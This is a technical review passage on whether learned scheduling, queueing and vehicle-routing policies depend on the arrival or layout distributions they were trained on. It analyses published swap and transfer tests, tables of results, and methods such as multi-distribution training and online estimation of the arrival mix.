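In *ORL*, Balaji, Bell-Masterson and colleagues (2020) studied online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and the policy either adds each item to a partly filled bin or opens a new bin. They trained a separate policy on each of three item distributions and tested every policy on all three. The score is the negative of the empty space left in the opened bins at the end. There is no queue, so changing the item distribution can't overload the system.

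The mix of item sizes affects how much space even the best policy wastes. Suppose bins hold 9 units and items have size 2 or 3. Three items of size 2 and one of size 3 fill a bin exactly, and so do three items of size 3. If 80% of the items have size 2, there are too few items of size 3 to combine with them, and waste grows in proportion to the number of items under any policy (*linear waste*). At 75%, the two sizes arrive in the three-to-one ratio that fills bins exactly, and the best possible waste grows only with the square root of the number of items (*perfectly packable*). At 50%, the best possible waste stays below a fixed limit however many items arrive (*bounded waste*).

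The main experiment used bins of 100 units and items of sizes 1 to 9, with 1,000 items per run, according to the paper. The linear-waste distribution contained only sizes 4 and 9, with size 9 twice as common. The perfectly packable distribution had seven sizes, and the bounded-waste distribution had all nine. Balaji and colleagues also ran two rules that aren't tailored to any distribution. Best Fit puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. Sum of Squares places items with the aim of keeping equal numbers of bins at each level of fullness. The table gives average scores over 100 runs, with the specialists' scores in bold.

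| Policy | Perfectly packable test | Bounded-waste test | Linear-waste test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on perfectly packable items | **−49.0** | −48.0 | −1358 |
| Trained on bounded-waste items | −47.6 | **−53.9** | −1368 |
| Trained on linear-waste items | −258.6 | −143.9 | **−880.2** |
| Sum of Squares | −56.5 | −56.6 | −2091 |
| Best Fit | −52.0 | −51.4 | −1314 |

Swapping the first two distributions makes no clear difference. The policy trained on perfectly packable items even beat the bounded-waste specialist on the specialist's own items, but by only 1.5 standard errors. The items' total volume is rarely a multiple of 100, so even a perfect packing leaves about half a bin empty on average. This sets a floor of roughly 49.5 units of waste, with a standard deviation of 29 from run to run. Both policies and Best Fit are within two standard errors of this floor in both columns. Because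 one way of packing can be practically optimal for both distributions, the swap has almost no power to detect whether a policy depends on its training distribution.

The policy trained on linear-waste items did much worse on the other two distributions. On perfectly packable items, it wasted 210 units more than the policy trained on them, and needed about 58 bins instead of 56. It also wasted five times as much as Best Fit, which uses no information about the distribution, so training on linear-waste items actively hurt its performance.

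The cause of the failure is less clear, because this policy was trained only on items of sizes 4 and 9, and about 45% of the perfectly packable items had sizes that were not in its training data. The policy may have depended on the training mix, or it may have handled unfamiliar inputs badly. In the bounded-waste test, 68% of the items had new sizes, yet the mismatch loss was only 90 units. Unfamiliar sizes could still be the cause, because the bounded-waste test also had more items of size 1, which fit into almost any gap.

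The reverse test is easier to interpret because both of the other policies had trained on plenty of items of sizes 4 and 9. On linear-waste items, they scored 478 and 488 points below the specialist. This is probably because more than a quarter of their training items had sizes 1 to 3, so a small gap in a bin would soon be filled. With linear-waste items, a gap of 1 to 3 units can never be filled. The specialist could learn to avoid such gaps, for example by filling a bin exactly with eight items of size 9 and seven of size 4.

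But Best Fit, which is not trained, also scored 434 points below the specialist. Not knowing the mix would therefore account for most of the loss. The policy trained on perfectly packable items scored 44 points below Best Fit, a difference of more than six standard errors, and this gap is better evidence that its training did harm.

The linear-waste scores also don't fit the stated set-up. Best Fit opens a new bin only when the item fits in none of the open ones, so at most one bin can have 9 or more units free. With 1,000 items of sizes 4 and 9, this limits the waste to about 730 units, but the reported average is 1,314. The runs were probably longer than stated, or the scoring was different. Comparisons within the column still hold if all five policies were tested under the same conditions. Longer runs, however, would expose two of the policies to more open bins than training did, making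 the comparison less clean even in this direction.

Balaji and colleagues also observed overfitting when they used networks saved much later in training, so the result of a swap can depend on when training stopped. The small problem with bins of size 9 would make a better swap test because its three distributions contain the same two item sizes and differ only in their proportions.

The product mix in factories changes all the time. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, trained a network to choose which lot of silicon wafers a free machine should process next. Their largest model represented a real chip factory with more than 1,000 machines. They trained the network with evolution strategies, which randomly changes the weights, simulates weeks of production with each changed network, and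 shifts the weights towards the versions that did best.

The network was trained on two loading scenarios and tested on others with different volumes and product mixes. It kept some of its advantage over the factory's own dispatching rules, which experts had tuned for each group of machines. It also fitted one training scenario better than the other. For both lateness and output, at least one scenario was slightly worse than under the factory's rules. The advantage was small to begin with, as the best results on the real factory were a 4% improvement in lateness and 1% in output.

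This result doesn't show how much the network depended on its training mix, because volume and mix changed together and the network was compared only with the existing rules. If its advantage shrinks in a new scenario, the reason may be that the rules suit that scenario better. Stöckermann and colleagues mention that one could retrain the network for each new scenario, which would supply the specialist policies missing from the comparison. They expect such policies to be less robust but ideally better optimised.

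The network scores each waiting lot by features such as its due date, waiting time and expected processing time. The features don't include the lot's product or that product's share of production, so any information about the product mix would have to be in the weights. The program also keeps updating the statistics it uses to rescale the inputs, so a swap test would have to freeze both the weights and these statistics.

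The gap between training and test scores is a poor guide, as an experiment on a much smaller model, with five machines, illustrates. Stöckermann and colleagues trained networks on one random sequence of machine breakdowns and tested them on new sequences. In the tests, a network that controlled enough of the machines still outperformed the fixed rule, though by less than in training. Training on more sequences narrowed the gap, but mainly because the training results got much worse.

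Neither of these studies reverses the frequencies of job classes while holding the load fixed, and neither do the tests of Decima and *REACH* or the transfer tests described below.

### Moving to a different system

A more drastic test is to train a policy on one computing system and run it on another. *RLScheduler* did this with four networks. Two were trained on job logs from real supercomputers, SDSC-SP2 and HPC2N, and two on synthetic logs, Lublin-1 and Lublin-2. A fifth log, from the Intrepid supercomputer, was used only for testing. The score is the average *bounded slowdown*, a job's total time in the system divided by its running time, with running times under ten seconds counted as ten. Lower is better, and the lowest possible value is 1.

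The table shows the results without backfilling, which lets small jobs run in gaps in the schedule. F1 is a fixed formula that earlier researchers fitted to simulations to keep slowdown low. It was the best of the five fixed rules on every log in this setting.

| Test log | F1 | Trained on Lublin-1 | Trained on SDSC-SP2 | Trained on HPC2N | Trained on Lublin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lublin-1 | 258.4 | **254.7** | 482.6 | 283.0 | 334.7 |
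| SDSC-SP2 | 1232.1 | 1543.4 | **466.4** | 1016.8 | 1329.4 |
| HPC2N | 118.0 | 169.9 | 300.4 | **186.4** | 236.0 |
| Lublin-2 | 698.3 | 665.5 | 805.2 | 648.5 | **724.5** |
| Intrepid | 8.4 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 9.8 |

The clearest mismatch involves SDSC-SP2. The network trained on that log scored 466 on it, while the other three networks scored between 1,017 and 1,543. The SDSC-SP2 network was also the worst of the four on each of the other three training logs. Scheduling well on SDSC-SP2 evidently requires different decisions, but the test can't show which feature of the log is responsible, because the four training logs differ in machine size, in the average gap between jobs (from 460 to 1,055 seconds) and in the average requested running time (from 1,695 to 17,024 seconds).

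The other rows are harder to interpret. On Lublin-2, two networks trained on other workloads beat the specialist, so either the specialist was undertrained or ten test sequences were too few. On HPC2N, the paper's transfer results give the specialist a score of 186.4, but its main comparison gives 117.0 for what appears to be the same test. The sign of the mismatch loss depends on which figure is right, because the network trained on Lublin-1 beats the specialist by 16.5 points under the first and loses by 52.9 under the second.

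*RLScheduler* claims that a transferred network will do no worse than a badly chosen fixed rule. That is a low standard, since the worst rule scored 22,275 on Lublin-1, but one network still failed to meet it. In the tests with backfilling, the SDSC-SP2 network scored 4.56 on the Intrepid log, while the worst fixed rule scored 4.12. F1, a well-chosen rule, did better than the network in 13 of the table's 16 cases where a network ran on a log it didn't train on. An operator with a new machine and no time for training would usually have been better off with F1. With time to train, a network could do much better than F1, since the one trained on SDSC-SP2 had a slowdown more than 60% lower than F1's on that log.

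The transfer test by Wigmore and colleagues covers many more systems. Each system had one server and four queues, with arrival and service rates drawn at random. One network of each design trained on five systems and then ran on 95 others. Both networks received the current system's arrival and service rates as inputs, so the test measures a slightly different ability, which is learning from five examples how decisions should vary with the rates. A network can fail this test without depending on any particular arrival distribution.

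The first design was a standard neural network. The second was a *switch-type* network, whose structure ensures that it is never less likely to serve a queue when that queue is longer or its link is faster. It allows only positive weights, so raising either input can't lower the queue's score. The costs below are divided by the cost of MaxWeight, a fixed rule, so a value below 1 means the network did better than MaxWeight.

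| Systems tested | Standard network | Switch-type network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 training systems | 6.90 | 0.860 |
| 5 training systems, ratios above 5 dropped | 0.907 | 0.860 |
| 95 unseen systems | 33.7 | 0.870 |
| 95 unseen systems, ratios above 5 dropped | 1.20 | 0.870 |

The standard network failed on 19 of the 95 unseen systems and on one of the five it had trained on, a rate of 20% in both cases. The 33.7 may therefore reflect poor training rather than a failure to generalise. But five systems are too few to estimate the failure rate on training systems precisely. The true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 70%, so the match may be a coincidence. MaxWeight kept the queues under control in all 95 unseen systems, so the network's failures there were avoidable.

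The remaining systems better show the effect of moving to new rates. The standard network's cost rose from 0.907 to 1.20 times MaxWeight's, while the switch-type network's barely changed, from 0.860 to 0.870. There were no specialists for the 95 systems, so we know only that the standard network's average mismatch loss on the systems it kept under control was at least 0.20 times MaxWeight's cost.

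The built-in rule may not account for all of the difference, because the two designs also process queues differently. The switch-type network applies the same small function to each queue separately, so five systems with four queues each give it 20 examples of how to score a queue. The standard network takes in all four queues at once and has to learn the role of each one. Testing a standard network that applies the same function to each queue separately would show how much of the benefit comes from sharing one function across queues.

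When Wigmore and colleagues instead trained a separate network for each system, the two designs performed equally well on their training systems, so those results did not indicate which design would transfer better.

In a routing version of the experiment, each network sent packets to one of eight servers. The standard network's cost was 0.571 times that of joining the shortest queue in training and 1.03 times on unseen systems. The switch-type network's ratio rose from 0.550 to 0.625. Exactly one packet arrived at every step in every system and only the service rates varied, so these increases show sensitivity to the servers, and the experiment didn't test a change in arrivals.

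Wigmore's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Network Control*, proposes a safeguard for networks that keep learning after deployment. When congestion becomes severe, a fixed rule that provably keeps the queues stable takes control. This could also make the results of a swap test easier to interpret. The fixed rule would take over in many of the unfamiliar states, so any remaining mismatch loss would be more likely to come from decisions in familiar states.

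### Schedulers for language models

Serving a language model is also a queueing problem, and requests can arrive in bursts. Two papers from 2026 deal with changing arrivals in this setting, and each shows another way a scheduler can depend on an arrival distribution. Neither paper's system is a fixed policy learned by reinforcement learning.

*LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) discusses WAIT, a scheduling algorithm that depends explicitly on the arrivals because it calculates its booking limits from their full sequence. A live service can't know that sequence in advance. An experimenter could run a swap test by calculating the limits from one sequence and then serving another. The test arrivals could come from a model the paper points to, in which the request rate jumps at random between several levels. A plain Poisson process has a constant rate, so it can't reproduce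 such bursts.

*Scepsy* (2026) describes a system that divides computing resources among workflows, each of which may call several language models. The system calculates an allocation for one workload, then keeps estimating the arrival rate and other statistics from live traffic. If the estimates differ enough from the original workload for several consecutive measurement periods, it calculates a new allocation. In the paper's tests, the new allocation was in place 138 to 369 seconds after the workload shifted.

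For those two to six minutes, the old allocation serves the new workload, much as in a swap test. A lasting shift therefore does only temporary damage, whereas a network with fixed weights would keep making the same mistakes. But the system ignores short bursts by design, so it serves each one with an allocation meant for a different workload.

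## What tests of learned vehicle routing have found

Vehicle routing can be static or dynamic. In static routing, a delivery firm knows all of the day's customers before the van leaves, so a learned policy can't learn a pattern of future arrivals, but it can learn the typical layout of customers. In dynamic routing, requests come in while the vehicles are on the road, as they do for a taxi company or for the packet routers described earlier. A good policy then sends idle vehicles to places where requests are likely.

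This difference affects how to interpret a failed test. In static routing, the policy sees the whole layout, and a single exact algorithm could find the shortest route for any layout given enough time. The ideal policy therefore doesn't depend on the layout distribution, and a network that does badly on new layouts has learned an imperfect method, like the CoinRun agents that ran past a visible coin. In dynamic routing, the policy can't see future requests, so the best decision can depend on their distribution.

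### Changing the layout of customers

Researchers usually train a network on customers scattered uniformly over a square, often 100 at a time, then freeze its weights and test it on other layouts. They may cluster the customers, "explode" the layout by clearing a hole in it, or "rotate" it by turning some of the customers about a point. The simplest task is the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through all the customers. In the delivery version, each customer also has a demand, and a vehicle has to return to the depot when it runs out of capacity.

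Comparing route lengths directly would be misleading, because clustered customers are close together and have shorter routes under any policy. Papers instead report the *optimality gap*,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{length of the policy's route} - \text{length of the best known route}}{\text{length of the best known route}}.$$

If the best known route is 8.0 units long and the network's is 8.4, the gap is 5%. If that reference route is optimal, the mismatch loss can't exceed the gap, because no specialist can beat the optimum. The loss is usually smaller than the gap, because a specialist network's routes are usually longer than optimal too. For delivery problems, the reference often comes from an imperfect search program, so a good network can find a shorter route and have a negative gap.

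*Learning with Foresight* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training the same network design, LEHD. Both used supervised learning, in which the network learns to copy near-optimal routes, instead of reinforcement learning. The standard version learned to predict the next customer, while the lookahead version also learned to predict the four after that. Both trained on a million layouts of 100 uniformly distributed customers.

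| Task and network | Uniform, 100 customers | Uniform, 1,000 | Rotated, 1,000 | Exploded, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesman, standard | 0.56% | 3.56% | 5.94% | 6.40% |
| Salesman, lookahead | 0.53% | 2.85% | 4.46% | 5.19% |
| Delivery, standard | 3.75% | 7.51% | 8.19% | 8.97% |
| Delivery, lookahead | 3.51% | 6.20% | 7.83% | 8.84% |

On the traveling salesman task, increasing the number of customers from 100 to 1,000 added 3.0 percentage points to the standard network's gap, and exploding the layout added another 2.8. On the delivery task, the number of customers mattered much more than their layout.

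The delivery rows also show that an improvement can depend on the training layout. Lookahead training cut the gap by 1.3 points with 1,000 uniformly scattered customers, but by only 0.1 on exploded layouts. This isn't a general pattern, since on the salesman task its advantage grew from 0.7 points to 1.2. These results can't fully separate the effect of layout from that of size, because Jiang and colleagues didn't test the changed layouts at the training size of 100.

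### Standard collections mix size with layout

Many papers also test on TSPLib and CVRPLib, two public collections of routing problems. These problems are closer to real use than synthetic layouts, but they differ from the training data in size as well as layout.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, POMO, a widely used network trained by reinforcement learning, had an average gap of 0.8% on TSPLib problems with fewer than 100 customers and 32% on those with 500 to 1,000. Its gap on uniform layouts also rose with size, from 0.1% at 100 customers to 22% at 500 and 41% at 1,000, so size alone would produce a gap of about 32%. The TSPLib results therefore don't show that POMO depends on the uniform layouts it was trained on and can't handle real ones.

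The same comparison gives a different result for the standard LEHD network. Its gap was 8.7% on TSPLib problems with 500 to 1,000 customers, but only 1.7% at 500 and 3.6% at 1,000 on uniform layouts, so something besides size probably made the gap larger. The lookahead version did better than the standard one in every other TSPLib size range but much worse in this one, with a gap of 15.6%. A few unusual problems may dominate the average in this range.

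Uniform layouts at matching sizes therefore control for problem size, just as the rate-only control accounts for arrival rate in a class-mix reversal. A single average over the whole collection (26.4% for POMO and 6.8% for standard LEHD) does not separate the effect of size from the effect of layout.

Comparisons with simple fixed rules would help too. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested published networks on unfamiliar problems without retraining them. Many did worse than *nearest neighbour*, which always sends the vehicle to the closest unvisited customer, and *random insertion*, which inserts customers into the route one at a time in random order. As in scheduling, the margin by which such a rule beats a network is a lower bound on the network's mismatch loss.

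### Training on several layouts

An obvious remedy is to train on more than one layout. With $K$ layout distributions $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the simplest version minimises a weighted average of the costs,

$$\min_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}[c_\theta(x)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $c_\theta(x)$ is the cost of its route on problem $x$, and the $w_k$ are shares that add up to one. Worst-case training instead minimises the largest of the $K$ expected costs. Suppose network A has gaps of 1% and 5% on two layouts, and network B has 3.5% on both. An equally weighted average favours A, while worst-case training favours B. The cost has to be something like the gap for this to work well. If it were route length, the "worst" layout would tend to be the most spread-out one, however well the network handled it.

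Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalization-Oriented Models for Vehicle Routing Problems with Mixture-of-Experts*, trace worst-case training for routing to Yuan Jiang and others, who sought good performance across several predefined groups of layouts. Another method, AMDKD, trains a teacher network on each of several layouts, then trains one student network to imitate them all. Miao and colleagues train on uniform, clustered and mixed layouts, and shift the weights $w_k$ during training towards the more informative ones. Their network contains several modules and selects which to use based on the layout. They test it on four layout types not used in training.

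They argue that a single fixed policy can't realistically do well on arbitrary distributions, citing the "no free lunch" theorems. This seems too strong for static routing, where an exact algorithm is a fixed policy that is optimal on every layout. In practice, a learned policy is limited by computing time, network size and training quality, and choosing among modules may help with those limits.

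### MixRoute and training on one layout

In *MixRoute*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) question whether training layouts need to vary. They trained only on uniform layouts of 100 customers and tested on 179 changed distributions, with 128 problems each. The changes cover nine families of layouts, customer demands, vehicle capacity and delivery time windows. Every test problem in this set has 100 customers, so problem size can't explain the results.

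MixRoute modifies POMO's network by changing its *normalisation*, the step that rescales the network's internal numbers between layers. POMO uses instance normalisation, which subtracts the average over the customers in the current problem and divides by their standard deviation. If a feature has the values 2, 4 and 6 for three customers in one problem and 20, 40 and 60 in another, both sets become the same three numbers, and the difference in scale is lost. Batch normalisation preserves this difference because it uses averages over many problems. Layer normalisation rescales each customer's numbers separately. MixRoute computes all three versions, and a small learned component sets how much of each to use for each customer.

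The table gives average gaps on delivery problems. AMDKD-POMO is the released AMDKD student model built on POMO, and LEHD-VCT+MEM is a version of LEHD trained on varied vehicle capacities and time windows.

| Network | Varied in training | Nine layout families | Changed demands | Changed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, instance normalisation | Nothing | 2.78% | 1.49% | 8.34% |
| POMO, no normalisation | Nothing | 1.08% | 1.47% | 4.35% |
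| POMO, batch normalisation | Nothing | 0.68% | 1.28% | 4.19% |
| MixRoute | Nothing | 0.56% | 1.24% | 3.36% |
| AMDKD-POMO | Layout | 1.16% | 1.87% | 5.53% |
| LEHD-VCT+MEM | Capacity, time windows | 2.14% | 2.59% | 1.68% |

MixRoute had the smallest gap on the layout families, ahead of the network trained on several layouts. But most of the improvement over ordinary POMO comes from dropping instance normalisation. Over all eleven kinds of change in the table, switching to batch normalisation alone cut POMO's average gap from 3.17% to 1.06%, and mixing the three kinds of normalisation cut it to 0.88%. The second reduction is small enough for chance to matter. When Yi and colleagues trained MixRoute four times and averaged the results on six kinds of change, it did slightly worse than the single batch-normalised network on ring-shaped layouts and changed demands, and better on the other four.

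A few extreme layouts account for much of ordinary POMO's average gap. Its gap was 43% when all the customers lay on a thin ring, and 51% when they lay on two vertical lines with three quarters of them on one line. If the ring covered a tenth of the square, 100 uniformly placed customers would all land on it with probability $10^{-100}$, so POMO had certainly never trained on such a layout. Uniform training data alone doesn't explain these failures, because MixRoute, with the same training distribution, had gaps of −3.3% on the ring and 1.6% on the two lines. The failures came from uniform training combined with instance normalisation, which the swap test alone couldn't have revealed. Training ordinary POMO on the two-line layouts would show whether it could handle them at all.

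Yi and colleagues also measured how far the network's average internal representation of the customers moves when the layout changes. The average barely moved in ordinary POMO but moved a lot in MixRoute. They don't claim that this movement causes the better performance. Instance normalisation subtracts each problem's own average, so the average representation would barely move whatever the network had learned.

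The results support the claim that networks trained on one layout can generalise much better than earlier tests suggested. They don't show that varied training adds nothing, because Yi and colleagues never trained MixRoute on several layouts. They compared it with released networks that differ from it in design and training as well as data. Some networks trained on a relevant kind of variation also had smaller gaps than MixRoute. LEHD-VCT+MEM had half of MixRoute's gap on changed capacities, and AMDKD-POMO had a gap of 1.1% against MixRoute's 2.1% on clustered travelling salesman problems. When the width of the delivery time windows changed, even ordinary POMO did better than MixRoute, with a gap of 7.7% against 12.6%. A fair test of the training data's effect would train networks with each kind of normalisation on one layout and on several, with the same amount of training for all four.

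### When requests arrive during the day

For a taxi company, the arrival distribution includes where requests come from. Suppose one taxi serves two stands ten minutes apart, and requests are rare enough that it is always free when one arrives. If 80% of requests come from the north stand, the taxi should wait there, and customers wait two minutes on average. If the shares reverse and the taxi still waits in the north, the average wait rises to eight minutes, while a specialist waiting in the south would keep it at two. The whole increase is mismatch loss, because the new requests are no harder to serve than the old ones. A change from 80% to 60% would cause no mismatch loss, because the north would still be the better place to wait.

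*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Routing and Pickup Problem* (Garces, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) varied how many requests arrived but not where they came from. The simulation used San Francisco taxi records, a map with 42 intersections, and three taxis. The researchers trained a network at low demand, about three requests an hour, to imitate a planner that simulates thousands of possible futures before each move.

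To measure changes in demand, they used the *Wasserstein distance*, the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another. If $f_{ij}$ is the amount of probability moved from $i$ requests a minute to $j$, the distance is

$$W = \min_f \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,|i-j|,$$

where the moves must turn the first distribution exactly into the second. Suppose that in training 95% of minutes bring no request and 5% bring one, which makes three an hour. If the test has one request in 15% of minutes, 10% of the probability has to move by one request, so the distance is 0.10. If the test instead has one request in 5% of minutes and two in another 5%, then 5% of the probability has to move by two requests, and the distance is again 0.10. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would be infinite in the second case, which lies outside the training support.

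Garces and colleagues reported waiting times on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The figures below are approximate total waits for all customers over an hour, converted back to minutes. The greedy rule sends each taxi to the nearest request, and the combined policy uses the network inside the planner's simulations.

| Distance from training demand | Greedy rule | Planner | Network | Combined | All requests known in advance |
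|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.017 | 16.7 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.067 | 29.4 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 19.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.117 | 55.3 | 40.1 | 44.9 | 44.5 | 15.3 |
| 0.15 | 62.6 | 45.7 | 61.8 | 49.1 | 20.4 |
| 0.35 | 269.5 | 242.1 | 289.9 | 247.4 | 201.3 |

Most of the rise in waiting comes from heavier demand on the same three taxis, since waits rose from 2.5 to 201 minutes even under a policy that knew every future request. But the network also got worse relative to the other policies. Its waits were at first much shorter than the greedy rule's, but at a distance of 0.35 they were 20 minutes longer. In a separate test at slightly higher demand, a network trained for that demand beat the greedy rule by about 20 minutes, which suggests that the mismatch added around 40 minutes. The cause could be that the network was still tuned to low demand, or that its training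 included few situations with so many customers waiting. Replanning made up for most of the loss, since the combined policy's waits were only about five minutes longer than the planner's.

Garces and colleagues proposed a "region of validity" with a radius of 0.114 around the training demand. When demand leaves it, the system switches to the network whose training demand is closest. In their example, switching improved the combined policy by 9%. They calculated the radius from

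$$\theta = (B + 0.75)\left(a + 2\sqrt{a}\right), \qquad a = \frac{-\log(1-q)}{X},$$

where $B = 6$ is the largest number of requests in a minute, $X = 5{,}000$ is the number of demand samples, and $q = 0.54$ is a chosen confidence level. With natural logarithms this gives about 0.17, not 0.114. The larger region would include the tests at 0.117 and 0.15, where the combined policy already did worse than the planner.

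A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't include anything about the taxis, the network or the waiting times. The radius measures how precisely 5,000 samples estimate a demand distribution. With 20,000 samples it would halve, although the same network would tolerate the same changes in demand. A region based on performance would end where the policy starts to do worse than a suitable reference. The network alone starts to do worse than the planner somewhere between 0 and 0.067. The table is too imprecise to narrow that range, because the difference at 0.017 is only 0.6 minutes, averaged over 50 starting positions and reported without error bars.

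## Training on varied arrivals and what a pass then shows

Garces and colleagues proposed switching between several networks when taxi demand changes. A developer can also build one policy for changing arrivals by training it on many arrival distributions, giving it the current rate or mix as input, or letting it learn about the arrivals while it runs. Each approach changes which arrivals are new to the policy, and so what a swap test measures.

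### Training on a range of arrivals

The simulator can draw a different arrival distribution for each training run. The training target is then the average score over these distributions, and a policy that can't distinguish them has to compromise. Suppose half the training runs in the one-server example have 80% high-value jobs and half have 20%. Always refusing low-value jobs averages 1.352 over the two mixes, and accepting everything averages 1.333. The best policy without memory accepts about one low-value job in eight at random and averages 1.353. On the 20% mix it earns 0.875, which is 0.058 less than the specialist, even though half of its training runs used that mix.

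If three quarters of the training runs had 20% high-value jobs, accepting everything would beat refusing, 1.133 to 1.104. So a policy trained on several mixes can still absorb its training distribution, which now includes the proportions in which the developer combined them.

A swap to 20% no longer tests new arrivals, but it does measure how much performance is lost to the compromise. Decima lost performance this way when it trained on a range of gaps, and routing networks trained on several layouts can too. Only arrivals outside the training range are new, so anyone reporting a pass should state that range. The range should also include distributions that call for different decisions. Refusing low-value jobs is best at every share from 40% to 90%, so a network trained across that range could still fail at 20%, just as one trained only at 80% would.

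### Telling the policy the rate or the mix

A policy that receives the current mix as an input can learn to refuse low-value jobs when the input is 0.8 and accept them when it is 0.2, instead of compromising between the two. The experimenter can change the input without changing the arrivals. If the policy has learned to use the input perfectly, swapping the two values makes it act like the specialist for the other mix, so it loses 0.113 when the true share is 0.8 and 0.076 when the true share is 0.2. A network that ignored the input and relied on a training mix of 80% would refuse low-value jobs whatever the input was. The wrong-input test therefore shows whether the network uses the input and how much it loses when the input is wrong. The loss depends on which side of 0.25 the input falls, so if the true share is 0.2, an input of 0.3 causes the same loss as one of 0.8. In systems with queues,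 a wrong input can also create a combination that never occurred in training, such as a long queue with a very low stated arrival rate, and the network may decide badly for that reason.

Jha, Hooper and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Best-Effort LLM Serving*, trained a router that sends each request to a small, medium or large language model. The large model gives the best answers but misses deadlines when too many requests arrive. The router receives the type of the current request, the number of requests each model is processing, and the current arrival rate, but not the mix of request types. In training, the arrival rate switched at random and four types of request were equally common.

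Jha and colleagues then tested the router on arrivals that switched abruptly between slow and fast. The router estimated the rate from the last five arrivals. If that means five gaps between Poisson arrivals, the estimated average gap has a typical error of about 45% even when the rate is steady. The router still reached at least 96% of peak performance in 1,264 windows of 20 requests, compared with 307 for a system that always used the large model. All 307 of that system's windows were perfect, however, while the router had 142 perfect windows. No router was trained on the bursty pattern, so the performance lost to the mismatch between training and test arrivals is unknown. Running the same test with the true rate as input would have shown how much the estimation errors reduced performance.

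Another test used requests of only one type at a time. The router received the true arrival rate, so only the mix of requests differed from training. It still outperformed each model used alone on three of the four types. It also did so on the fourth, HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, except at low arrival rates, where it only matched the large model.

The router's decisions suggest why. The medium model achieves 78% of the large model's accuracy on HellaSwag and 94% to 96% on the other request types, so with an even mix it makes sense to keep the large model free for HellaSwag. If every request is HellaSwag, there are no others to divert, so some should go to the medium model when the large one is busy. Jha and colleagues found that the router still favoured the large model, which they describe as optimal for the training mix but slightly less so for the new one. The router seems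 to have absorbed its training mix, even though it handles changes in rate well.

### Estimating the arrivals from experience

A policy can also work out the mix for itself. Suppose that in the one-server example it starts as if it had already seen 8 high-value and 2 low-value jobs. It adds every arrival to these counts, including jobs lost while the server is busy, and refuses low-value jobs as long as the high-value share of its counts is above 0.25. If the true share is 0.2, then after $n$ arrivals the estimate is on average

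$$\frac{8 + 0.2n}{10 + n},$$

which falls to 0.25 at $n = 110$. A policy that starts with counts of 80 and 20 has the same initial estimate of 80%, but needs 1,100 arrivals to change its decision.

Each policy loses 0.076 per unit of time compared with the specialist whenever it is refusing low-value jobs. The average loss over a run, ignoring chance variation, is as follows.

| Arrivals per run | Starts with 8 and 2 | Starts with 80 and 20 | Always refuses |
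|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.076 |

With 100 arrivals, all three policies fail equally. With 10,000, the policy that started with 8 and 2 appears not to depend on its training mix, although it made the wrong decision at the start of every run. Plotting the loss against the time since the change is therefore better. The loss stays flat for the policy that always refuses, and falls towards zero for the other two after about 110 and 1,100 arrivals.

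The plot needs many runs. At this mix, even with identical arrival streams, the experimenter needs about 2,000 arrivals to distinguish a loss of 0.076 from chance. One long run can't provide them, because the policy that started with 8 and 2 usually changes its decision long before then. Eighteen fresh runs of 110 arrivals each would provide about that many. Individual runs also vary a lot. The estimate first reaches 0.25 after 110 arrivals on average, with a standard deviation of 84. It can then rise above 0.25 again, which adds an average of 30 more arrivals with wrong decisions.

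The policy takes longer to detect a smaller change but loses less reward per arrival in the meantime. Starting from 8 and 2, it needs about 37 arrivals to switch if the true share is 0.1, 110 if it is 0.2, and 550 if it is 0.24. The total reward lost before it switches is about 5.5, 4.2 and 3.8 respectively, so the total loss varies much less than the delay.

The starting counts can come from training. Suppose each training run has its own mix, and a network with memory learns to estimate it as well as possible. If the training shares follow a beta distribution, the standard choice for an unknown share, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the matching starting counts are 8 and 2. With a standard deviation of 4 points, they are 80 and 20. The more varied the training mixes, the faster the network adapts. If every run had exactly 80%, training would not reward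 adapting.

A policy can adapt faster by forgetting old arrivals, but then its estimate stays noisy. If it used only the last five arrivals, it would react almost at once. But when the true share of high-value jobs is 0.2, two or more of those five would be high-value 26% of the time, and the policy would then refuse low-value jobs. These refusals cause a loss of roughly 0.01 that a longer run would not remove.

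### Forecasting arrivals with a language model

Zhang and colleagues' factory-scheduling system adapts without changing any weights. A language model uses past arrival times to predict how many jobs will arrive in the near future and in the period after that. A planner uses these forecasts to simulate possible futures before each decision. If recent forecasts were too low or too high on average, the next prompt includes an instruction to correct for this.

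In a test where the arrival rate rose and fell smoothly, this feedback raised the correlation between predicted and actual arrivals from 0.12 to 0.93. With the same planning strategy, the lateness penalty fell by 41%, from 6,771 to 4,011. The lower penalty is the more useful result. Zhang and colleagues calculated the 0.93 after subtracting each problem's own average, but don't say whether they did the same for the 0.12.

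Across the four arrival patterns described earlier, the full system's lateness penalty was 6% to 21% below that of the best of eight fixed rules when each step of a job had to use a particular machine, and 22% to 46% below when there was a choice of machines. The system generates a new forecast when arrivals differ too much from the last one, or when that forecast no longer covers the planning period. This takes about 18 language model calls per run, compared with 7,191 if every simulated future needed its own forecast. The threshold for generating a new forecast also affects how long the system keeps using an outdated one after arrivals change, so a plot of the loss over time would be useful here too.

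These tests varied only the timing of arrivals. The language model forecasts how many jobs will arrive but not their types, which the planner fills in from a reference distribution fixed before testing. If the mix of job types changed, the planner would keep simulating the old mix. A test that reversed the mix could therefore reveal a mismatch loss that the four timing patterns could not.

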